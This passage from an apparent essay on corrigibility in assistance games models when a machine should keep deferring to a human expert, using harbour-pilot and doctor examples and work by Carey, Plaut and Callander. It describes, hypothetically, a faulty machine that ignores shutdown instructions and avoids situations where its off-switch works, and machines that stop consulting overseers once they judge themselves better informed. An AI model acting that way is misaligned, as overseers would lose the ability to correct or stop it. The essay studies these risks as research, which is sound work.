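Defenders of assistance games reply that this loss of deference is harmless if the human's true goal is among those the machine considers. A machine that has learned exactly what people want, and can achieve more of it than they can, serves them better by carrying on than by deferring. Stuart Russell adds that the machine need not consider the exact goal. If it considers one so close that pursuing it would give people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

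Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and it may still be wrong when it stops. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to state would leave the machine's final estimate far from what people value. So the two mainly disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. If it could, giving the machine uncertainty about human goals only postpones the problem. Designers would still need a learning rule that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence, though the delay could be valuable if the machine takes a long time to reach its final estimate.

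### A wrong sign in the model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can produce such a model. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) A machine chooses between an action worth 2 − 52θ to the human and an action worth 1. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the machine believes that the first action is worth 2 + 52θ. It expects at least 2 from that action whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

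In 5% of cases the machine has the error and θ is 1, which lowers the expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. A shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to stop when told, the human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This is worth 1 when the machine works and 0 when it does not, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid situations in which the shutdown button works if it can.

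The machine in this game could learn θ perfectly and still choose the disastrous action. Neth objected that the off-switch argument relies on designers getting the machine's prior probabilities right, and Carey's game shows that it also relies on them getting the payoffs right.

Designers can rank obedience strictly above the machine's other goals, so that deference doesn't depend on the machine having more to learn. Benavoli and colleagues' follow-up proposed this for shutdown instructions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives compliance with human commands this kind of priority over the ordinary task, so learning more about the human gives the agent no reason to stop complying. The paper also proves that responding to human control and benefiting people are logically independent. An agent may bring about bad results by always obeying a poor pilot, or good results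 while ignoring a good one.

### Learning how good the pilot is

So far the hidden information has been a goal, which stays the same while the machine learns it. In the harbour example, the pilot and the machine share a goal, and the machine defers because she judges better. As before, following her verdict is worth 5(2q − 1) if she is right with probability q. Following the machine's own sensor, which is right 70% of the time, is worth 2.

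Suppose first that her type is her skill level, and that q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6:

| What the machine does | If q = 0.9 | If q = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always uses its sensor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learns q, then chooses | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The machine still defers to the better pilot after it learns q, which is all there is to know about her type. Knowing that she is right nine times in ten does not tell it what she thinks of the next manoeuvre. It now has more reason to defer to her, since doing so is worth 4 instead of 2.5. It stops deferring only to the weaker pilot, whom it should not have been following.

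The machine can learn q fairly quickly from a record of verdicts and outcomes. The probability that she is the better pilot rises from 50% to 91% if she is right in nine of the first ten manoeuvres, and falls to 4% if she is right in six.

However, the machine may stop deferring too soon. If p is the probability that she is the better pilot, deferring is worth 1 + 3p, so the machine should defer when p is above one third. A mistake on her first manoeuvre lowers p to 0.2. A machine that considers only the next manoeuvre would then switch to its sensor, although even the better pilot makes a first mistake one time in ten. It can discover its error only by continuing to listen to her while it steers by the sensor. Two correct verdicts would then raise p to 0.36, and it would defer again.

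A robot does not always need to know the human's skill level. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on the values that best fit the human's past orders takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes, as long as the human's errors follow the noisy-choice formula. This guarantee does not hold for the robot that is optimal when its assumptions are correct.

### Learning what she thinks today

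Now suppose the pilot's type is her reading, meaning her verdict on the manoeuvre at hand. Once she says "safe", the machine has learned her type completely, and asking again today would be pointless. But tomorrow she will have a new reading of a different manoeuvre. If the cases are unrelated, today's verdict doesn't change the 50% chance that tomorrow's manoeuvre is safe.

Over 200 manoeuvres, following her is worth 800 and following the sensor is worth 400. Her advantage is 2 per manoeuvre from the first day to the last. The one-round off-switch game cannot represent an advantage that lasts. The paperclip argument covers many rounds, but it assumes that people want the same thing throughout.

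The machine's reason to consult her lasts, but its reason to defer to her may not, because if it acquired better evidence of its own, it might hear her verdict and still overrule it.

### Learning her whole rule

The objection is most serious if her type is her judgment rule, because a machine that has learned the rule may no longer need her judgment.

Suppose the machine predicts her verdict correctly 95% of the time, and that its misses are unrelated to whether she is right. It then judges a manoeuvre correctly in two situations: when it predicts her and she is right, or when it mispredicts her and she is wrong. Their combined probability is

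0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Acting on the machine's predictions is worth 5 × (1.72 − 1) = 3.6, compared with 4 for asking her. If asking doesn't reduce the payoff, the machine should ask. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.5, asking is worth only 3.5, so the machine should act alone. More generally, if the machine predicts her verdict correctly with probability m, asking her adds 8(1 − m) before any such reduction. With a reduction of 0.5, the machine should stop asking once m exceeds 0.9375. As m approaches 1, it should stop even if the reduction is very small.

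This depends on which verdicts the machine gets wrong. It would be right 95% of the time and earn 4.5, more than she does, if it mispredicted her only when she was mistaken, but it would earn 3.5 if it mispredicted her only when she was right. How often machines copy experts this well is an empirical question, and the percentage of matching verdicts is not enough to answer it.

The machine can also ask about some manoeuvres and not others. Suppose it can tell that all its misses fall within a certain tenth of the manoeuvres. If it asks only about those, it gets the full value of her judgment and loses only a tenth as much by asking, which is worth 4 − 0.05 = 3.95.

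Current language models don't decide whether to ask for help in this way. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or use an expert's answer. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, and answering alone never scored below 0. When the penalty for consulting the expert was at least 1.5 points, a model that did so scored at most −0.5. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of those trials.

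The models' requests for help hardly changed with the expert's stated accuracy, so there is little reason to think they defer because of expertise. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by at least 42 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. Fine-tuning reduced the points the models lost through poor choices by 59% to 87%, so developers can train much of this behaviour away. A designer who wants a machine to keep consulting people should not rely on it.

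### What the pilot sees and the machine does not

Learning the rule makes the pilot unnecessary only if the machine can apply it. Suppose that in a fifth of manoeuvres her verdict depends on how the water looks behind a breakwater, where the ship has no camera. Even with her rule learned perfectly, the machine has to guess what she sees there and gets her verdict right half the time. It therefore predicts her verdict correctly in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of manoeuvres. Asking adds 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 deducted for asking, so the machine should keep asking. If it can identify the manoeuvres that depend on the hidden water, it should ask only about those, which is worth 3.9.

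More records of her past verdicts will not change this, because she will keep giving different verdicts on manoeuvres that the machine cannot tell apart. The machine therefore has reason to defer to her until someone installs a camera.

The machine must also recognise that it is missing something. If its model omits the water behind the breakwater, it may attribute the pilot's changing verdicts to carelessness. Milli and colleagues simulated a similar mistake by omitting some of the features that mattered to the human from the robot's model. The robot obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more than it needed to, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what a pilot takes into account should therefore include too many features in the machine's model rather than too few.

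Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys for the first few rounds, ten in their simulation. It then takes each order separately, finds the values that would best explain it, and checks whether the ordered action is best under those values. It nearly always should be, so if it often isn't, the robot's model is probably missing a feature, and the robot goes on obeying.

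Carey shows that a machine can pass such a test with a badly wrong model. In his example, the machine treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It correctly predicts that the human will always choose "that action", so it stops deferring and always performs the bad one. A machine could make the same mistake with the pilot if it recorded turns with and without a tug simply as "turn". It would predict her actions perfectly in categories that are too coarse to include her skill.

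### Asking a mentor less and less often

People who worry about fully updated deference see the end of deference as a danger, but other researchers treat it as a goal, provided the machine stays safe while it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ask when a machine can rely less and less on a human mentor without causing a disaster in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024).

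In each round of their model, the machine sees a case and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities across all rounds is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The machine's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The machine never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking. The mentor follows one fixed rule but need not be perfect.

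Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice carries over to similar cases, which they call *local generalization*. If an agent in case x takes the action the mentor would take in case x′, instead of the one the mentor would take in x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

Their first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the machine asks the mentor falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, the machine's worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means the mentor could be certain to avoid catastrophe while the machine is almost certain to cause it.

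To prove this, they divide the possible cases into narrow bands and choose the safe action separately for each band, so that advice about one band gives no information about the next. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 32,000 bands and L equal to 1, at least 31,000 bands never receive a question, and the machine guesses wrongly in about half of those. Each wrong guess adds less than one chance in 60,000 of catastrophe, but there are nearly half a million of them, so the machine's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2%.

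A mentor's rule is learnable if it comes from a sufficiently limited class. One measure of a class is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which it contains a rule for every possible pattern of verdicts. Suppose the pilot allows manoeuvres only below some wind speed, and the machine has to learn that speed. For any single wind speed, some rule of this kind allows the manoeuvre and another stops it, but no such rule allows it in a stronger wind and stops it in a weaker one, so the VC dimension is 1. It is 8 in the harbour with eight cases and all 256 rules, and in the construction with separate bands it grows without limit as bands are added.

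By Plaut and colleagues' second theorem, regret and the rate of asking can both fall to zero if the machine knows a class that contains the mentor's rule and one of two conditions holds. Either the class has a finite VC dimension and the cases are not too concentrated in any small region, or the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the cases one at a time could force on the best learner. The wind-speed rules fail this stricter Littlestone test, because the opponent can always choose a speed between the strongest wind known to be allowed and the weakest known to be forbidden. The paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent chooses the cases.

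The machine in their proof gives each candidate rule a weight and lowers the weight when the rule disagrees with the mentor. It occasionally asks her at random, and it also asks whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which she recommended the action it is about to take. The weights make its mistakes rare, and asking about these distant cases keeps each mistake small.

The machine may still need to ask for help for a very long time. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives a limit on the number of questions that grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. Halving the guaranteed rate of asking takes 16 times as many rounds with one dimension, and about four million times as many with ten. This is because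 the machine needs advice about cases close to any it meets, and covering a space with more dimensions takes many more cases. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real machine might need far fewer questions.

In the 2025 paper, the machine's actions also determine which situations it meets next, including some from which it can never return. It has to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would have from the same starting point, so poor results still count against it after it gets stuck. Plaut and colleagues prove that its average shortfall per round and its rate of asking can again both fall to zero.

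Both theorems concern a judgment rule applied to cases the machine can fully observe, so they don't cover a pilot who sees water that the machine can't see. The 2025 paper also assumes that the machine can perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which its authors describe as a major open problem.

A machine with no mentor can still protect itself by declining to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) gives the machine a safe option worth 0 in every case, much like stopping the ship. The machine can learn to do well if the cases keep coming from the same source. If every case is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be worth more than 0, but a pilot can tell it.

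### When the harbour or the pilot changes

All these guarantees assume the mentor's rule stays fixed. If a port dredges its channel or begins to admit longer ships, the pilot may need a new rule, and the machine's copy of the old one becomes less useful. Suppose the accuracy of its predictions of her verdict falls from 95% to 80%. Acting on them is now worth 2.4, while asking her is worth 3.5 after the deduction for asking, so the machine again has a reason to ask.

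But a machine that has stopped asking no longer receives the pilot's verdicts, so it may not detect a change such as the dredging. It can guard against this by still asking about a few manoeuvres at random. Before the dredging, each question reduces the payoff by 0.5 and the pilot's verdict adds 0.4 over the machine's own prediction, a net loss of 0.1. Asking about one manoeuvre in five therefore loses only 0.02 per manoeuvre on average. In the first hundred manoeuvres after the dredging, the pilot would contradict the machine on about four of the 20 questions, instead of about one. Without these checks, the machine would lose 1.1 on every manoeuvre after the dredging, compared with asking.

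Conditions can also expose an existing difference. Two rules may agree in calm weather and disagree in a gale, so observing thousands of calm passages may not be enough for a machine to identify which rule the pilot follows. The robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example had similar trouble inferring from a single move which of two goals the person had. If both goals had called for exactly the same moves, the robot could not have learned from them which goal it was.

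*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares testing advanced AI to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The essay warns that if a system consults an overseer only when it thinks she knows more, she will eventually become irrelevant to it. For the pilot, the risk is that the machine decides in calm water that she no longer knows more than it does, and still believes this when a gale arrives.

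A change in the harbour is a reason to ask the pilot only if she handles it better than the machine does. If the dredging confuses her too and her accuracy falls to 70%, the machine's sensor, assuming it still works as before, is just as accurate and costs nothing to use. Her skill may also fade because the machine has stopped consulting her, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The occasional questions would then give her some practice, and comparing her answers with what happened to the ships would show whether she was still worth asking.

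## Expertise as one fact or as many

How long a machine should keep consulting an expert depends on how much each answer reveals. In the standard economic model of advice, the expert knows only one number that the other party doesn't, so one honest recommendation reveals all her private information. *A Theory of Policy Expertise* (Callander, 2008) gives the expert far more private information, and this changes the conclusion about who ends up making the decision.

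### A recommendation that gives everything away

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Messages are *cheap talk*, which means that they cost nothing and nobody can check them. The sender's private information is one number, θ. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, write the simplest version as

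outcome = θ − action.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is θ points above its target, and each unit of a drug lowers it by one point. His doctor knows θ, but the patient knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. The patient chooses the dose and wants to end up on target, but the doctor would rather leave him 4 points above it, perhaps because people blame her when a patient faints. Each loses the square of the difference between the resulting blood pressure and the one they wanted.

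If θ is 34, the doctor's favourite dose is 30. But if she honestly recommends 30, the patient, who knows about her bias, adds 4 and takes 34. He also learns what every other dose would do. For example, 10 units would leave him 24 points high, and 20 units 14. Callander calls expertise of this kind *invertible*, because a single recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert.

The doctor can see this coming, so she has a reason to shade her advice downwards, and the patient has a reason to discount it. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium she reports only which of several ranges θ falls in. (According to Kono and Kandori (2021), their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, but the theorem is correct.) With these numbers she can use at most two ranges, 0 to 28 and 28 to 40, and the patient responds with a dose of 14 or 34. When θ is exactly 28, she wants a dose of 24,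 which is halfway between the two, so she has nothing to gain by naming the wrong range. The average losses are:

| Arrangement | Patient's loss | Doctor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| He gets no advice and takes 20 units | 133 | 149 |
| She tells him which range θ is in | 49 | 65 |
| She chooses the dose | 16 | 0 |
| He learns θ and chooses | 0 | 16 |

The patient and the doctor would both be better off if he let her choose the dose than if he acted on the best advice he could get from her. But he can't be trusted to leave the choice to her. Once she has named her dose, he will want to add 4 units, so she won't name it. Callander was interested in the same problem between legislatures and government agencies. A legislature may gain by leaving a policy to a specialised agency, but it can overrule the agency once the agency's proposal reveals what the agency knows.

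### An expert who knows a whole path

In Callander's alternative, learning the result of one action tells the layperson only a little about the others. He and later co-authors represent the link between actions and outcomes as a *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path that a walk with many tiny steps can approximate. Each step adds a fixed amount, called the *drift*, plus a random push up or down that is independent of earlier pushes. If μ is the drift per unit and σ² is the variance per unit, then moving *a* units along the path changes the outcome by μ*a* on average, with variance σ²*a*.

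Callander and Lambert's *Communication in a Complicated World* (2016) describes the expert's advantage as a continuum of correlated pieces of information, whereas earlier models gave her a single piece. The expert knows the whole path, while the layperson knows only its starting point and the values of μ and σ².

Suppose now that everyone knows the patient's pressure starts 40 points above target. Each unit of the drug lowers it by one point on average, but his body responds irregularly, with a variance of 10 per unit. If he learns what 30 units would do, he can predict the effect of 31 units fairly well, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, but for 40 units the standard deviation is 10 points.

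Aybas and Callander measure the *complexity* of a decision by variance divided by drift, σ²/|μ|, which here is 10. With no doctor to ask, the patient takes 35 units, which leaves him 5 points high on average and gives an expected loss of 5² + 350 = 375. Taking 40 units would put him on target on average, but the extra variance would raise his expected loss to 400.

Now let the doctor recommend the smallest dose that leaves him exactly 4 points high, and suppose that this is 30 units. He knows that she chose it to suit herself, and he can still take more. If he adds x units, his expected loss is

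(4 − x)² + 10x = 16 + 2x + x²,

which is lowest when x is 0. He therefore takes 30 units. A smaller dose is no use to him either, since his pressure would be more than 4 points high at every dose below the one she named.

If the variance were 4 per unit, his expected loss would be (4 − x)² + 4x, which is lowest when x is 2. He would take 32 units, and the doctor would go back to shading her advice. In general, with no upper limit on the dose, the patient accepts the recommendation if and only if

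b ≤ σ²/(2|μ|),

where b is the doctor's bias. In other words, complexity must be at least twice the bias.

This solves the commitment problem, because the patient leaves the decision with the doctor without having to promise anything. Callander's theory predicts that a legislature can delegate only issues that are complex enough, though the support he cites is anecdotal. The standard model, which has no such uncertainty about neighbouring actions, implies that a biased expert never keeps control unless someone prevents the other party from taking it back.

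### Accepting advice that suits the adviser

Aybas and Callander found that even when an expert's bias is too large for this condition, she can get, in equilibrium, exactly the outcome she would choose with full authority. This holds although the decision-maker knows she is biased and can ignore her. They offer the result as a formal basis for Kenneth Arrow's 1963 remark that patients have to delegate much of their freedom of choice to physicians.

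The patient is like the robber who knew that some code would open the safe but not which one. If the range of doses is unlimited, the patient can be certain that some dose above the recommended one would suit him better, but he doesn't know which, and the wrong one could be much worse. Aybas and Callander call this *response uncertainty*.

For larger biases, the range of doses has to be limited. There may then be no available dose that lowers the patient's pressure as far as even the doctor wants, so she recommends the dose that gets closest, which is also the best one for him. He can't tell from her recommendation whether she has reached her own ideal, in which case he should take a little more, or has found the lowest point on the whole path, in which case every other dose is worse.

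Compromising by adding a small amount to the recommended dose would leave the patient worse off on average. If the recommended dose is the lowest point, his pressure must be higher at every dose nearby, and a jagged path rises steeply from its lowest point. The expected rise grows at first like the square root of the extra dose, which shrinks more slowly than the extra dose itself (the square root of a hundredth is a tenth). The possible gain grows only in proportion to the extra dose, so for a small enough increase the expected harm is greater. If the range of doses is narrow enough, larger increases aren't worthwhile either. Unlike the argument for an unlimited range, this one doesn't require the patient to dislike risk.

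In one numerical example, the outcome starts at 2, complexity is 1, and the expert's ideal outcome is about 1.21. If the range of actions were unlimited, the decision-maker would accept her advice only if her ideal were at most 0.5. But if the available actions stop at about 0.79, he accepts it. Within that range, the outcome path reaches her ideal more often than not, so he follows her advice even though their interests probably conflict.

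Several conditions have to hold for this:

- Both parties must prefer the expert's ideal outcome to the starting point.
- The range of actions must be narrow if the bias is large.
- The expert must know the result of every available action. If she knew only about doses up to 20 and recommended 20, the patient would learn nothing discouraging about 21.

The kind of facts the expert knows also matters. In another of Aybas and Callander's examples, she knows two things the decision-maker does not: the position of the line relating actions to outcomes, and whether it slopes up or down. If he thinks the two slopes are equally likely, he follows her recommendation, because adjusting it in either direction is as likely to hurt as to help. But if he gives one slope a probability of 60%, he moves a fifth of the way from her recommendation towards the action that would be best for him under that slope,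 and she no longer advises honestly.

In a third example, the expert again knows only two things, but her advice is much more secure. The decision-maker's ideal action is either one or two places beyond the one she recommends, and every action other than the ideal and the recommended one is disastrous. If her bias is 4, he loses 16 by accepting the recommendation. If he guessed between the two possible ideal actions, he would lose nothing half the time and 160,000 the other half. So expertise can consist of very few facts and still be hard to take over if a near miss is bad enough. A pilot who steers between rocks may be in this position.

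Like most games of advice, this one has several equilibria. Aybas and Callander argue that we should expect the one that favours the expert because it passes a demanding test devised by the economist Joseph Farrell. The test allows an expert to depart from the expected code and say something in ordinary language that the listener has reason to believe. No equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game passes this test. Aybas and Callander could not rule out that another equilibrium of their own game passes it too, although under a related test every equilibrium that passes has the same outcome.

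### A recommendation with the alternatives attached

Doctors often describe treatments other than the one they recommend. *The Power of Referential Advice* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, 2020) studies whether this helps the patient or the doctor. In the paper's model, the expert can hide a result but cannot falsify one, and she always prefers the smallest possible action. In the blood-pressure example, she would be a doctor who wants to prescribe as little as possible.

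Suppose first that the doctor reveals the effect of one dose and the patient takes it. For the same drug as before, Callander and colleagues' result implies that this dose must leave him between 0 and 5 points above target. His loss is therefore at most 25, compared with an expected loss of 375 without advice. The doctor gains nothing, since on average he takes at least the 35 units he would have taken without her advice.

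She can do better by showing him more. Suppose 20 units would leave him 7 points high, for a loss of 49. If she tells him only that, he will take 22 units, where his expected loss is 45. But suppose 21 units would leave him 7.4 points high, and she shows him the results of every dose up to and including 21. He must then estimate the effect of any higher dose from the result at 21 units, and the lowest loss he can expect is 49. Since that is no better than the loss at 20 units, he takes 20, and she has talked him out of the extra medicine without telling him anything false.

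Callander and colleagues call a recommendation *referential advice* when it comes with information about other options. They found that such advice can be so persuasive that, more often than not, it leaves the decision-maker worse off than no advice would. He still wants it because it prevents rare disasters. They conclude that decision-makers benefit from rules that require experts to keep their advice simple. A machine that consults a human whose aims differ from its own therefore has reason to be careful about asking her to explain her advice, since she chooses what the explanation includes.

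### When the expert wants the same thing

These experts all have slightly different goals from the people they advise. In an assistance game the payoff is shared, so b is 0 and most of the strategic difficulty disappears. The doctor names the dose that brings the patient to his target, and he takes it, whether or not the drug is predictable. He has no wish to override her, and the outcome is the same whoever has the final say. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) likewise finds that news that removes the conflict between an adviser and her principal restores full communication. Callander's theorem about delegation therefore gives a machine in an assistance game no new reason to defer.

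The two models still differ in how much the patient has learned. Suppose the doctor recommends 30 units, he takes them, and his pressure is exactly on target. A month later he develops a heart condition, and his target drops by 10 points. In the simple model, each unit lowers his pressure by exactly one point, so he can take 10 more units and would gain nothing by asking her again. In the complex model, the drug is irregular, and his best guess without her is to take 5 more, for an expected loss of 5² + 50 = 75. If he asks her again and some dose reaches the new target, his loss is 0, so her second answer is worth 75.

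If a machine took the patient's place and its designers had used the simple model for the irregular drug, it would treat the effect of every dose as known after one recommendation. It would then give 10 more units without asking the doctor. It would calculate an expected loss of zero, when the true expected loss was 100. Representing the doctor's expertise as one number thus makes a machine stop deferring to her too early, even when it has the same objective as she does.

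If messages are free and the doctor can put the whole path into words, she should describe it all at the start, and after that the patient has no reason to come back to her. He has a lasting reason to consult her only if what she knows is costly or difficult to pass on. Game theorists have studied this obstacle separately from conflicting interests. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012) considers a sender and receiver whose interests are aligned but whose messages can be garbled, and cites work by Joel Sobel on cost and complexity as further barriers to perfect communication.

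Suppose each number the doctor communicates reduces the shared payoff by 2. She can convey everything she knows about the predictable drug with one number, which lowers the payoff by 2. A table for the irregular drug, with one entry for each dose from 1 to 40, would lower it by 80 and still omit the doses in between. Naming the right dose for today's target lowers it by only 2, so the table is worth writing only if the patient would otherwise ask more than 40 times. If the doctor can see the target and set the dose herself, deferring to her avoids even that reduction.

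An expert can also give a machine more than one answer but less than the whole table. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019), which concerns senders who want to persuade, recommends adding new messages for the most common or important situations first and leaving unlikely ones lumped together. A machine that learned from a doctor this way would have the least information about unusual patients, so it should leave those patients to her.

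An expert may know the effects of some actions but not others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a principal who shares an agent's payoffs but is unsure what the agent believes. The principal would have to defer completely to the agent's expectations to prefer delegating every possible decision, so the paper also develops weaker conditions for delegating in particular contexts. For example, a doctor might know a drug's effects well up to 40 units but be guessing beyond that, in which case it would make sense to defer to her only about doses up to 40 units.

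Callander's model is still a Bayesian game, so it is not an argument against types. The expert's type in it is the entire path, and Harsanyi's attribute vector could be of any length. Callander showed that a type consisting of one number can give the wrong answer about control, and that a larger type can correct it. Economists still use one-number types where they suit the question. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), for example, a manager observes a single state of the market, and headquarters decides how much discretion to allow. The use of larger types has also spread, and *Learning in a Correlated World* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) surveys it in research on search, communication, innovation and competition.

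Even the larger type leaves out one part of skill. The patient can swallow any dose the doctor names, just as the robber could type any code, but a pilot's skill may lie in adjusting the rudder from second to second as the ship swings. The moment for each adjustment would pass before she could tell someone else to make it.

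## Skill at working out what everyone can already see

Callander's expert knows a path that the layperson cannot see. A chess grandmaster has no such advantage over a beginner who knows the rules, because both see every piece on the board. The grandmaster still wins, so chess is a good test of whether a hidden type can represent skill.

### Players who know everything that follows

Standard game theory has trouble with chess because of a short argument:

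1. A player in a standard Bayesian game knows every logical consequence of what she knows.
2. The best moves in a chess position are a logical consequence of the rules and the position.
3. Two players who know the rules and see the position therefore both know the best moves, and cannot differ in their skill at finding them.

The assumption in the first line is called *logical omniscience*. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) traces it to the usual definition of a state as a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every state she considers possible. Theorems are true in every consistent state, so she knows all of them. The second line holds because the rules limit how long a game can last, so someone with enough time could work backwards from every possible ending.

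Standard players could still differ in what they want or in what they know about an opponent's habits. But if White can force checkmate in three moves, both would immediately see how. In Garber and colleagues' terms, each player's view of the board is redundant, so the grandmaster and the beginner, playing as a team, would do equally well whichever of them chose the moves.

In an example from Lipman, a person can take $100 or a box, which is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1 and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit is not a 1. The box then contains $200 in every consistent state, so the standard theory treats it as a certain $200 and predicts that she will take it. But if she has no idea what the digit is, she would give the box a 90% chance of containing the money, and if she is very cautious, she may prefer the $100.

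Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its standard axioms, admitted in 1967 that it requires a person who bets on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to remove this requirement would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

### Treating an unsolved problem as uncertain

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He proposed that a possibility remains open for a person until she knows it is false, and that she may not know everything that follows from what she knows. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, also held that probabilities can change through thought alone, and gave chess as one example. A player might give a queen sacrifice a 30% chance of winning, then raise it to 95% after ten minutes of analysis, although the board has not changed.

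A modeller can use types again by treating "the sacrifice wins" and "the sacrifice loses" as two states, a player's analysis as a signal about which one holds, and a grandmaster as a player with an accurate signal. But if the sacrifice does win, the state in which it loses is logically impossible. Philosophers call such states *impossible worlds*.

Lipman points out three problems with simply adding impossible worlds to a model. The extra worlds give an agent more choices to compare, which is odd if the agent is supposed to have limited reasoning ability. Some of the worlds are bizarre, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. And the usual theory requires the agent to have sensible preferences after learning anything, even that envelope A contains $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

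Lipman's solution is to work backwards from what people choose. If someone takes the $100, she must think the box could be empty, so the model includes a world where it is. If she reacts differently to two logically equivalent statements, the model includes a world where only one of them is true. She then maximises expected utility over this larger set of worlds. Lipman proved that such a model exists if her reactions to information are consistent in a certain sense and some technical conditions hold.

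This kind of consistency excludes an ordinary chess player. Suppose she can calculate three moves ahead. From position A she can see how to force position B, and from B she would see how to force checkmate, but the checkmate is too far ahead for her to see from A. Lipman's condition implies that if she learns from A everything she would learn from B, and she would learn from B that she can force checkmate, then she must learn that from A too. He acknowledges that the condition rules out anyone who has a fixed amount of time for reasoning.

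The condition also excludes a player who has noticed that a bishop is pinned and that only this bishop protects the queen, but wouldn't realize she can win the queen unless someone mentioned the two facts together. Combining facts like these is a large part of chess tactics.

Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, identifies a more general difficulty. If anything can be true in an impossible world, it is easy to model an agent who cannot make even the simplest deduction, but much harder to model one who, like most chess players, makes the easy deductions and misses the hard ones.

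This approach keeps expected utility, but it does not always guarantee that free information helps. Good's proof averages over a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Halpern and Pucella (2007) show in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that an impossible world may make both "the sacrifice wins" and "the sacrifice does not win" true, or neither. The probabilities of the two answers can then add up to more or less than 1, and the proof no longer works. A modeller can avoid this by allowing only worlds in which exactly one of the two is true. Thinking, like free information, then never hurts on average by the player's own estimate, provided she is certain she will revise her probabilities correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rational people should not be certain that they will.

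### Knowing what one can compute

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed *algorithmic knowledge* in 1994, in which an agent knows whatever she can compute. As Halpern and Pucella describe it, the model gives each agent an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" when asked about a statement, and she knows the statement if the answer is "yes". A beginner's algorithm might look for checkmates in one move, and a grandmaster's for checkmates in six. If a position has a checkmate in three, the beginner's algorithm answers "?" and the grandmaster's answers "yes". The model therefore treats the two players as having the same information but knowing different things, which seems right.

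Computer security researchers use the same idea to model an eavesdropper who has intercepted an entire encrypted message but cannot decode it. They specify which operations she can perform, such as decoding a message when she has the key, and treat her as knowing only what she can work out with those operations.

The disadvantage of algorithmic knowledge is that it obeys almost no general laws. A player may know that she can win a rook, and know that winning a rook would win the game, without knowing that she can win the game. What she knows depends entirely on the algorithm the modeller writes for her, and nobody can write down the algorithm of a grandmaster who cannot explain how she finds her moves. In such cases Halpern and Pucella suggest listing the statements the person can settle. The modeller can use this list to reason about what the person knows, but not to predict what she will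 make of a new position.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, model a decision-maker who chooses an algorithm and whose payoff depends on both its answer and how much computing it takes. For example, someone without a computer might win $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer, or get $1 for passing. Most people would answer if the number is 15 and pass if it has twelve digits. The decision-maker's type is the information she starts with, and the model represents her skill separately, as the set of algorithms she can choose from.

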